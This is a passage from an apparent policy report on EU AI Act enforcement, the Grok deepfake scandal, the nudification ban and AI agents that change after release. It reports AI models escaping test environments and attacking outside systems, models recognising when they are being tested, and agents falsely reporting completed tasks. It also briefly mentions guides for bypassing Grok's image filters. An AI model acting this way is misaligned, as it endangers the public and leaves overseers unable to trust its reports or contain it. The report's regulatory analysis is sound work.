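Biology is harder still. Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, which meets the lower of two thresholds, CB-1. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, which would meet the higher threshold, CB-2. Anthropic released the model with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

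MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, examined the public evidence for the same judgement about a related model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and noted that it depended on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test MCNAIR knew of for the higher threshold dated from May 2026. Trials with people are at least as good as evidence, and may be better, because they come closer to what an attacker would do. But they are slow, and Anthropic has already released version 5.2.

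A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of records from tests and from ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked a random test record as more test-like than a random ordinary one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for chance. Volkswagen's engineers had to program its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, but a language model can detect that a question looks artificial without being programmed to.

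Developers also keep revising the tests. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) noted in the model's system card, its published safety report, that it had updated some of the tests of alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). It also added Astra's results on the new versions.

The tests are still useful. OpenAI, for example, restricted Astra because of what its tests found. But tests are good at showing that a model has a dangerous ability and much worse at showing that it doesn't, since a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used the wrong method. The Code's margin for error is supposed to allow for this, but there is no accepted method for deciding how large it should be.

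### Legal status and signatories

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a provider that follows it can expect "more legal certainty and trust" than one that uses other methods. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity a toymaker gets by following a harmonised standard. The AI Office checks whether signatories keep their commitments, but the law does not require it to assume that the result is safe.

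By the end of 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies and organisations as signatories of the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list either.

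Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still meet the Act's requirements and demonstrate by other adequate means that they do, as manufacturers must when they depart from a standard. Because the Code is voluntary, Meta's objection that it goes beyond the Act is weaker. The objection still has some force in practice, because the Code is the only detailed guide available and the AI Office will probably compare any other method with it.

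The lack of standards for general-purpose models is understandable, since CEN and CENELEC were already years late with those for high-risk systems, and standards describe settled practice, which hardly exists for these models. But the Act treats the Code as a stopgap until a standard appears, and the Commission has not started the process that would produce one. The Code's chairs therefore asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

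### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could only talk to providers until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order safeguards, impose fines and have a model withdrawn or recalled. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over such models. The European Commission still prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The office has good reason for caution, because its model evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the Code's chairs had supported a proposal to expand the AI safety unit to 100 staff.

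The first test came almost immediately, in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. A small-business association told Tech Policy Press that Europe had responded with "silence". Incident reports under the Code are not public, so Benifei's complaint alone does not prove that OpenAI missed the five-day deadline.

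On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

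In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, which dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) made public on the 9th. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

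On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Office had not announced a fine or a recall in its first four months with enforcement powers.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it reaches the market, and both breaches happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the breaches as failures to assess risk during internal research. To support this, the Commission can point to the Code, whose signatories agree to assess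 risks throughout a model's life, including its development. But the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act.

The exemption makes sense for ordinary products. If a prototype toy injures a factory worker, workplace safety law applies, and the public is in no danger until the toy goes on sale. But a model with internet access can harm the public while its developer is still testing it. Placement on the market is therefore a poor trigger for duties meant to address this risk, and Chapter V only partly solves the problem by making some duties start earlier.

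### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Critics see a conflict of interest in the Code, because the company that profits from releasing a model also decides how dangerous the model is allowed to be. In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI risks, wrote to EU leaders with the support of researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argued that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify those declarations itself, for example on compute and test results. OpenAI's revisions of its framework support this criticism because they show that a company can rewrite its limits as its models approach them.

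Defenders of the Code answer that nobody yet knows where to set a fixed limit. Aviation regulators can require that a catastrophic failure be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours because engineers have decades of accident records and can calculate how often parts fail. No comparable figures exist for a model that might help someone build a weapon. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung made a version of this argument in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They thought risk estimates were too unreliable to decide releases on their own, and recommended relying mainly on thresholds for what a model can do. But they also thought that regulators, not companies, should ultimately set limits on risk.

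The defenders are right to oppose fixed numerical limits. A legal limit set in July 2025 would have depended on tests that models have since outgrown, and a provider could have passed them all and claimed to be safe. But this does not explain why companies should be free to change their own limits. The AI Office could publish guidance that a provider may not loosen a risk tier once a model has reached it, unless the provider first gives the office its reasons. This would be a small addition, since the Code already requires providers to record how and why they change their frameworks, and it would not require agreement on how likely a disaster is.

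The AI Office also has every signatory's unredacted framework, so it can see where one company's limit is looser than another's. Outsiders will find that comparison difficult, because providers only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

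## Grok's sexualised images and the ban on nudification apps

Sexual abuse is not one of the four risks named in the Code of Practice. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter when its chatbot, Grok, began producing sexualised pictures of real people in the winter of 2025–26. Within a year, the EU had banned the kind of tool that makes such pictures.

### What Grok produced

Grok, which is available on its own website and inside the social network X (formerly Twitter), gained the ability to edit pictures on X in late December 2025. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*, describe the "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls that followed. Users could reply to someone's photo with a short request, and Grok would post the altered picture in public. Many asked for a bikini or transparent underwear, and some went much further.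 Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes pictures of children undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes suffering physical harm.

Vergnolle puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures that Grok posted on X in 11 days. About one in 200 appeared to show a child in a sexualised way, which gives some 23,000 across all 4.6 million. The same method gives about three million sexualised pictures of all kinds.

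This is an estimate, and the true number could be lower. Some of the pictures may not meet the legal definition of child abuse material. The group also did not look at users' requests, so its total does not show how many pictures were of real people who had not consented. But even if the true number of child images were a tenth of the estimate, Grok would have posted one about every seven minutes.

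X at first held its users responsible. Its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that on 7 January Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and of minors. xAI then limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and in mid-January it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

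The restrictions only partly worked. In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly (summarised in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*, 2026).

Regulators reacted within weeks. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January. The European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and said the risks "seem to have materialised", as the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) reports. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises X because the company has its European base in Dublin, followed in February.

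### Which rules already applied

| Law | Applied to Grok in January 2026? | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk list | No, not until December 2027 | Nothing, because editing pictures is not a listed use |
| AI Act, transparency duties | No, not until August 2026 | Labels on deepfakes |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | To newer models, but without fines until August 2026 | Documentation, and risk assessment for the most powerful models |
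| Digital Services Act | Yes | Assessment and reduction of the platform's risks |
| GDPR | Yes | A legal basis, and an impact assessment before high-risk processing |

The AI Act's own rules would have made little difference even if they had applied earlier. None of the eight areas on the high-risk list covers strangers humiliating one another online, so the Commission could not have added this use to the list. The transparency duties help viewers who might mistake a fake for a real photo, but they do little for a woman whose colleagues are sharing a naked picture of her that is labelled as fake.

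The rules for general-purpose models came closer to covering Grok's images, since signatories of the Code must also consider risks other than the four it names. But apps that undress women in photos have existed since 2019, when the models behind them were tiny by today's standards. xAI could reasonably have argued that the danger was not specific to the most advanced models, and so not systemic.

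The Digital Services Act (DSA) fitted the case best. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content, every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission is examining whether X assessed these risks before it introduced Grok, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*.

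Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes from the companies' legal and technical links that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have covered it. She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

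The GDPR applied too, because a photo of an identifiable person is personal data, and so is a fake nude made from it. X would struggle to show that its legitimate interest in offering the feature outweighed the interests of the people it undressed. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* explained that a platform that finds systemic risks under the DSA will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Data protection authorities had already used the GDPR against such tools. In October 2025 Italy's Garante ordered the company behind Clothoff, an app that undresses people in photos, to stop processing Italians' data.

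Two laws therefore required X to consider the danger before releasing the feature. Both leave that check to the company, and the DSA had no objective test that could have shown X's "low risk" rating to be wrong. Once the pictures were spreading, a regulator could only investigate, and DSA enforcement is slow. The Commission opened its first DSA case against X in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine. The Grok case was still open at the start of December 2026.

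Neither law copes well with small sites that only undress people. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated pictures on a live page. Another 22 appeared on pages that put their portrait or biography beside a link to an undressing tool, and many of the remaining results were old search entries. Shultz and colleagues criticise EU law for acting after the harm, relying on victims to find and report the pictures, and reserving its strongest duties for the largest platforms, although most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites.

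### What the ban covers

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that also postponed the high-risk rules, added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, including to systems already on the market.

One ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. The consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, a formula from the GDPR. The other ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 directive. This ban has an exception for work such as police investigations and safety testing.

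These definitions would catch almost any image generator, since most can produce such a picture if someone tries hard enough. Parliament and the Council therefore limited what suppliers are responsible for. A provider may not supply a system in either of two cases:

1. Producing this material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system's design, training or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

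The second case covers general-purpose tools such as Grok. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider that runs its system through a website may also have to monitor for misuse. Forbidding such use in the terms of service would not be enough, although a provider can keep an assistant off the high-risk list by forbidding its use for hiring.

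A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for private, non-professional reasons, as most of the people who asked Grok for these images did, so criminal law has to deal with them. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish manipulated sexual images of someone without consent.

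The ban also does not cover fake pictures of women in bikinis, which many of the requests that caused the Grok scandal asked for. It applies to pictures showing sexual activity, genitals, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts, and the preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people that show none of these. Lawmakers excluded them to protect uses such as virtual changing rooms in online shops. They could have protected those uses by requiring consent for any sexualised picture, but courts would then have had to decide what counts as sexualised.

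Models that anyone can download are harder to regulate. In April 2026 AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* supported the ban but argued that open-source providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. Lawmakers largely accepted this. The regulation does not hold providers responsible for results that require significant technical modification, and their duties when misuse is reported depend partly on how they released the system. But it does not define "significant". Someone can download a small add-on file that teaches an image model to draw nudes and install it in a few minutes, so the modification is easy even though its effect is large. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of such models. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments on them until 8 January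 2027.

### The 2021 warning about intention

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned the sale of AI systems that manipulate people, but only if the system used its techniques "in order to" distort their behaviour. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that few sellers would admit to this intention. A seller could offer a general-purpose system and let its customers configure it for manipulation. The two scholars compared this with stalkerware, software for secretly tracking a partner's phone, which companies disguise as a tool for parents.

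Lawmakers partly addressed the problem in 2024, when they extended the ban on manipulation to systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, whatever the seller intended. The 2026 bans go further. If they had depended on intended purpose alone, xAI could have answered that Grok is a general assistant and that its users were to blame, which is close to what X's safety account said. That answer is irrelevant because the bans also cover foreseeable results and missing safeguards. An authority can prompt Grok for the forbidden images and check whether it produces them.

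Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius would still have grounds for criticism, because a seller can now offer a capable model with respectable safeguards and leave others to publish the add-on that removes them. The regulation also does not specify how many failures "reliably" allows. A filter that stops 99.9% of requests would still let through 1,000 in every million.

The avoidance they predicted also matters less for the specialised sites, whose advertising makes their intended purpose obvious. The difficulty with these sites is finding the people who run them.

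### Enforcing the ban

Providers and deployers that break the ban risk the highest fines in the Act. National authorities generally enforce it, but the AI Office has exclusive power over AI systems inside very large platforms, including Grok on X. On 2 December the Commission used its DSA powers to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* lists the requests. They make sense because people mostly find the apps through app stores and search engines.

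Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online that afternoon, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), which cites research by the think tank that published the study of MEPs. The ten sites had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP and herself a target of deepfakes, compared the ban to a speed limit without speed cameras. One afternoon is too short to judge any law, but the one site that had apparently gone was subject to Estonian law, which suggests that the ban will work best against operators that an EU authority can reach.

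For AI inside a large platform, the AI Office is supposed to start from the platform's own risk assessment under the DSA, but X's assessments left Grok out. The Commission may use information it obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. X could therefore stop the AI Office from using evidence that the Commission has been collecting since January.

### A fast correction or one scandal at a time

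The ban was very quick by the standards of EU legislation. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, five weeks before the surge of images. Members of the European Parliament proposed the ban in March, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators agreed on it in May, and it applied within a year of Grok's first pictures. Its test is also better than the original Act's, because it is based on what a tool does as well as what its seller says.

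However, much of this speed was luck. Only a new law can add to the Act's list of banned practices, and a bill to amend the Act was already before Parliament.

Lawmakers had also foreseen the harm. Parliament and the Council signed the directive on violence against women on 14 May 2024 and the AI Act on 13 June, so they were dealing with sexual deepfakes in one law while finishing the other. They treated the pictures as a crime committed by users and required only a label from the makers of the tools. The AI Act also obliges the Commission to review the list of banned practices every year. The Omnibus proposal of November 2025 came after the first review was due but contained no ban on undressing apps, although users had been asking Grok to undress women since at least May 2025.

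Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than enforcing the existing ones. She is probably right about X, since the DSA already required the company to anticipate the problem. A second law will not help much if the Commission cannot finish a case under the first. Her argument is weaker for the small sites, which the DSA's strictest duties do not cover.

The more convincing reading is that the Act handles such uses one scandal at a time, because the ban's test, which is its best idea, covers only two kinds of material. A tool that reliably produces fake videos of a named person taking a bribe, or clones a voice well enough to defraud that person's parents, may be just as poorly guarded and its misuse just as foreseeable. The Act still requires little more than labels for it. Parliament and the Council defended the narrow scope as a way to protect free expression and the freedom to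 run a business, and a general ban on foreseeable harm would leave providers guessing which outputs were illegal. But Parliament and the Council could have let the Commission add kinds of material under the same test, while keeping the power to object, as they do when it extends the high-risk list.

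## AI agents that change after release

Grok was already on the market when it gained the photo-editing feature that caused the scandal. Product safety law treats changes after release as exceptions, but software companies update their products every few weeks, and some AI systems now change their behaviour without an update.

Such changes matter most for agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. According to *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent differs from an ordinary chatbot in that it breaks a goal into smaller tasks, uses outside tools such as a browser or a payment system, changes things beyond the conversation (it sends an email or deletes a file), and adjusts its plan to the results. For example, an agent can file a refund claim rather than just explain how to do it.

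Suppose a vendor sells lenders an assistant that reads loan applications arriving by email, compares them with the bank statements in the lender's files, recommends whether to lend, and pays out the loans that a loan officer approves. Scoring borrowers is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so from December 2027 the vendor, as provider, must assess the assistant before the first sale. A year later, the vendor has replaced the underlying model, a loan officer has connected a new tool, and the assistant has built up a memory of past cases.

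### When a change requires a new assessment

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a change after release as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the system must then go through the assessment again, even if it stays with the customer that already has it. If a customer or another third party makes the change, that party becomes the provider and is responsible for the assessment.

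Recital 128 of the AI Act takes the idea of substantial modification from product law and gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. According to Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the *Blue Guide* treats a changed product as new if the change goes beyond the original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on anything the change does not affect, so a second assessment may cost much less than the first.

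Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation. The 2021 proposal limited this exception to learning systems, and its definition of substantial modification, which Digital Policy Alert's *Title I* reproduces, did not mention planning. Lawmakers later added the reference to foreseen or planned changes, so a provider can now also plan for updates that its own engineers will make.

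### Where planned changes came from

The Commission credited product law with the idea of substantial modification but named no source for the exception for changes planned in advance. The closest precedent is a proposal for medical devices that use machine learning, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in April 2019. A manufacturer would describe in advance what it intended to change and how it would test each change, and the FDA would review this plan together with the device. Changes within the plan would then need no new application. Congress put the idea into law in December 2022 under the name "predetermined change control plan". The Commission's 2021 draft used the word "pre-determined" for much the same arrangement, so its drafters had probably read the FDA's proposal. Medicines regulators had already accepted similar plans, before the FDA's proposal, for changes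 to how a company makes a drug.

Under EU medical device law, by contrast, planning a change can trigger a review instead of avoiding one. A manufacturer must tell its notified body about any planned change that could affect a certified device's safety, and get approval before making it. Schnurr recommends borrowing something else from this field, the official guidance on software changes, which has a flowchart and examples of significant and minor changes.

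The AI Act adopted the American idea of a plan for future changes, but without the outside reviewer. For a loan assistant, as for most listed uses, the provider assesses its own system and so approves its own plan. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A plan to "replace the model with a later version" would cover almost any change. An inspector could more easily check a plan that allowed only versions that wrongly refuse no more than 8% of creditworthy applicants in any age group, on a named set of test cases. The Act calls for a detailed description of planned changes, and the Commission could interpret "detailed" to require limits like these.

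Even a well-planned change to one product can cause problems in another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one company's software scores patients' risk before surgery, and another company's uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first company updates its software as planned, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The update changes the distribution of scores, but the second company tested its alarms on the old distribution, so they may now miss patients who are getting worse. Judged separately, neither product has undergone a substantial modification.

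### Monitoring and incident reports

The Act relies on post-market monitoring to catch failures that nobody predicted. Under the amended Article 72, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, a provider must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies. Where relevant, this includes its interaction with other AI systems, so the makers of the hospital software would have to look for the problem with the alarms. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Omnibus instead requires the Commission to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to listed uses.

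The lender must also monitor the assistant in use and tell the vendor about serious incidents. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* defines these incidents by much the same harms as the Code of Practice, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline for telling the authorities is again 15 days. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the Commission to read the duty broadly.

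A large payment to the wrong account would be easy to recognise as an incident, but a discriminatory refusal is much harder to recognise because the pattern appears only when someone compares many refusals.

### The vendor updates the model

When the vendor replaces the underlying model, the agent needs a new assessment if the first one did not provide for the change and the change affects compliance. The vendor is responsible for the new assessment because it made the change.

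It is hard to decide what "affects compliance" means when the Act gives no figure for accuracy and the standards are unfinished. Suppose the new model makes fewer mistakes overall but wrongly refuses 12% of creditworthy applicants over 60, up from 8%. This affects compliance with the rules on bias, even though an engineer might call it an improvement. It would also exceed the limit in the stricter plan above, so a new assessment would be due.

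The vendor can find this out before the switch by running both models on the same past applications. It has less control if the model's developer makes the change. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested whether two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 could tell if numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. A careful vendor would tie its product to a dated version of the model, but developers eventually withdraw old versions.

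Small updates can also add up to a large change. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks for this, but warns about the cost. The checks make most sense for systems like the loan assistant, which the provider assesses itself. A notified body's certificate for a listed use expires after four years at most, so an outside assessor eventually looks again, but a self-assessed system has no certificate to expire.

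### A loan officer adds a tool

A loan officer connects the assistant to a service that searches for applicants on social media. The assistant then bases its recommendations partly on data that the vendor never tested. This could make them less accurate or less fair, so adding the service is probably a substantial modification. If so, the lender becomes the provider and must carry out the assessment, because the officer acts on its behalf.

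The answer changes if the vendor offered the tool in a catalogue and tested it beforehand. Nannini and colleagues consider choosing tools from a documented catalogue to be covered by the first assessment. A vendor has a weaker argument that it foresaw every other tool because it built the assistant to accept any of them. The definition refers to changes foreseen or planned *in the assessment*, and the vendor cannot have assessed a tool it had never heard of.

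The lender would at least be better off than the recruiter's firm that ranked applicants with a general chatbot. The lender's vendor sold the assistant for a high-risk use, so it can hardly avoid having to help by forbidding anyone to turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

The vendor may never learn about the tool. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the original provider about a modification. The vendor can see which tools the assistant uses if it runs on the vendor's own servers, but may not if it runs on the lender's. The lender's managers may not know either. The surest remedy is to make the product accept only approved tools. Nannini and colleagues recommend similar limits for security reasons. An agent that summarises email, for example, should have permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. The software that connects the agent to the mailbox should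 enforce this, because a model may not follow a written instruction.

### Memory changes the assistant's behaviour

The assistant keeps notes on how officers decided past cases and consults them on new ones. At one lender, a few officers are wary of self-employed applicants and often reject them even when the assistant recommends approval. After some months, the assistant recommends rejecting self-employed applicants it would once have recommended approving, although its code, model and tools have not changed since it was sold.

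Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent's behaviour can vary. Documented behaviour, such as using information from earlier in a conversation, raises no problem. Retraining the model on customers' data may be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it. They consider the hardest case to be unplanned drift, such as when an agent's memory gradually shifts what it does.

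Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a growing memory even though the code and the model stay the same. If the vendor set limits on what memory could alter and the drift stays within them, no new assessment is due. If the drift goes further, the vendor would probably have to do one, since the officers only did their jobs and modified nothing. Clearing the memory would help more than a new assessment, because the memory would have changed again by the time the vendor finished assessing it. The Act separately requires providers of learning systems to limit feedback loops, in which biased results influence later ones, and an authority could rely on that rule without deciding whether a modification had taken place.

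Detecting the drift takes time. Suppose the lender gets 50 applications a month from self-employed people, and the assistant used to recommend refusing 30% of them but now recommends refusing 40%. In the first month, it would recommend 20 refusals instead of the expected 15, but chance alone would produce 20 or more in about one month out of twelve. After six months, the total would be 120 instead of 90. Chance would almost never produce that, but by then the assistant would have recommended refusing about 30 more people than it would have before the drift. The vendor cannot speed this up by combining data from all its customers, because each lender's assistant has its own memory.

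Replaying old cases would be faster. Every week the vendor could run the same few hundred past applications through the assistant with its current memory and compare the answers with those it gave when new. To find the cause of a difference, the vendor would also need saved copies of the memory from earlier dates.

### What *AI Agents under EU Law* concludes

Nannini and colleagues, some of whom work at AI companies and non-profit groups, studied EU legislation alongside the January 2026 working drafts of the main standards for the AI Act. Only the quality management draft had been through public enquiry, so confidentiality rules kept them from quoting the others. They instead described the scope of those drafts and inferred from the Act what any such standard would have to contain, so their account of the unpublished standards is an informed prediction.

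They also sorted agents into nine types and listed the laws that apply to each type's actions. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one built in much the same way to manage someone's email mostly has to meet transparency and data protection rules. They concluded that a provider should start by listing all the actions its agent can take outside the conversation, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

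On human oversight, they argue that training that rewards evasion, even by accident, can teach a model to evade supervision, so the means of stopping an agent must lie outside the model. They cite tests in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. A vendor therefore can't monitor an agent by asking it what it did, and has to record its actions separately.

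Their main conclusion is that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This is persuasive, because a provider that cannot tell whether its system has moved beyond what it assessed cannot show that the system still complies. But the conclusion applies only to drift that cannot be traced. They propose taking regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and permissions, and reviewing the agent whenever its behaviour moves past a set threshold. A vendor that did this for the loan assistant could trace much of its drift. They are also wrong to describe the requirements as already binding, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply when they wrote in April 2026 and have since been postponed.

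They see the most serious problem in the test inherited from product safety law, which assumes that a modification happens at a specific time. This is a fair criticism of the *Blue Guide*, but it applies less to the AI Act, which at least lets providers assess a range of future behaviour in advance.

### Agents that nobody assessed

Most agents are not high-risk, so their providers never carry out a conformity assessment. If the vendor sells the same technology as a general office assistant, it can add payments, memory and a new model without triggering the rules on substantial modification, because there is no earlier assessment to compare the result with.

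Such an agent can also enter a high-risk area without being told to. For example, a manager might ask it to deal with a full inbox, and it might rank the 40 job applications it finds there. Article 25 makes a person responsible for changing a system's purpose, but here nobody chose the new purpose. Schnurr considers the provision poorly suited to this case and asks the Commission for guidance.

In an answer published in spring 2026, the European Commission said that agents are not a separate legal category, because the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. It added that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in designating it as having systemic risk. It called its thinking on agents "only preliminary", and said that a system's evolution in principle has no legal consequences unless the system is high-risk.

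The Commission's May draft guidelines on high-risk systems extend to agents that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox. That would probably cover a group of agents that a company sets up to recruit staff. It is less clear whether the guidelines cover an agent managing an inbox that happens to include job applications. The Commission must also publish guidelines on substantial modification (European Commission, *Article 96*), and the AI Office was still working on them in June.

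The Commission is right not to define agents, since any definition would soon be out of date. The more serious gap is in the rules that apply after release. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) notes that providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no monitoring duties comparable to those for high-risk systems, and need not exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on their models. The paper proposes keeping one main responsible party before release, but afterwards requiring everyone in the supply chain to share the information the others need. For the office assistant, that could mean the model's developer warning the vendor that the latest version of the model sometimes pays the same invoice twice.

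### How other industries handle change

Defenders of the Act can reply that regulators have long dealt with products that change, or whose faults appear late, by monitoring them in use. Aviation, medicines and software security are the usual examples.

Aviation companies must report dangerous occurrences quickly, and authorities can order changes to every aircraft of a type. Major design changes also need approval in advance, so safety does not depend on monitoring alone. Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when that approval is weak. After first analysing the safety of a piece of flight-control software, Boeing made it much more powerful, and the American regulator did not examine the change properly. After the first crash in October 2018, pilots received new instructions while the aircraft kept flying. A second crash followed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

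Monitoring medicines after release catches unusual harms more easily than common ones. In 2021 regulators took only weeks to notice that AstraZeneca's covid vaccine could cause blood clots, because the clots came with low platelet counts, a very rare combination. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale from 1999 to 2004 although it raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common, so doctors had little reason to blame the drug, and it took controlled trials to establish the link. Loan refusals are also common, so a wrongful one gives little reason to suspect the AI agent. Replaying old applications would give the vendor something close to a controlled trial at a much lower cost.

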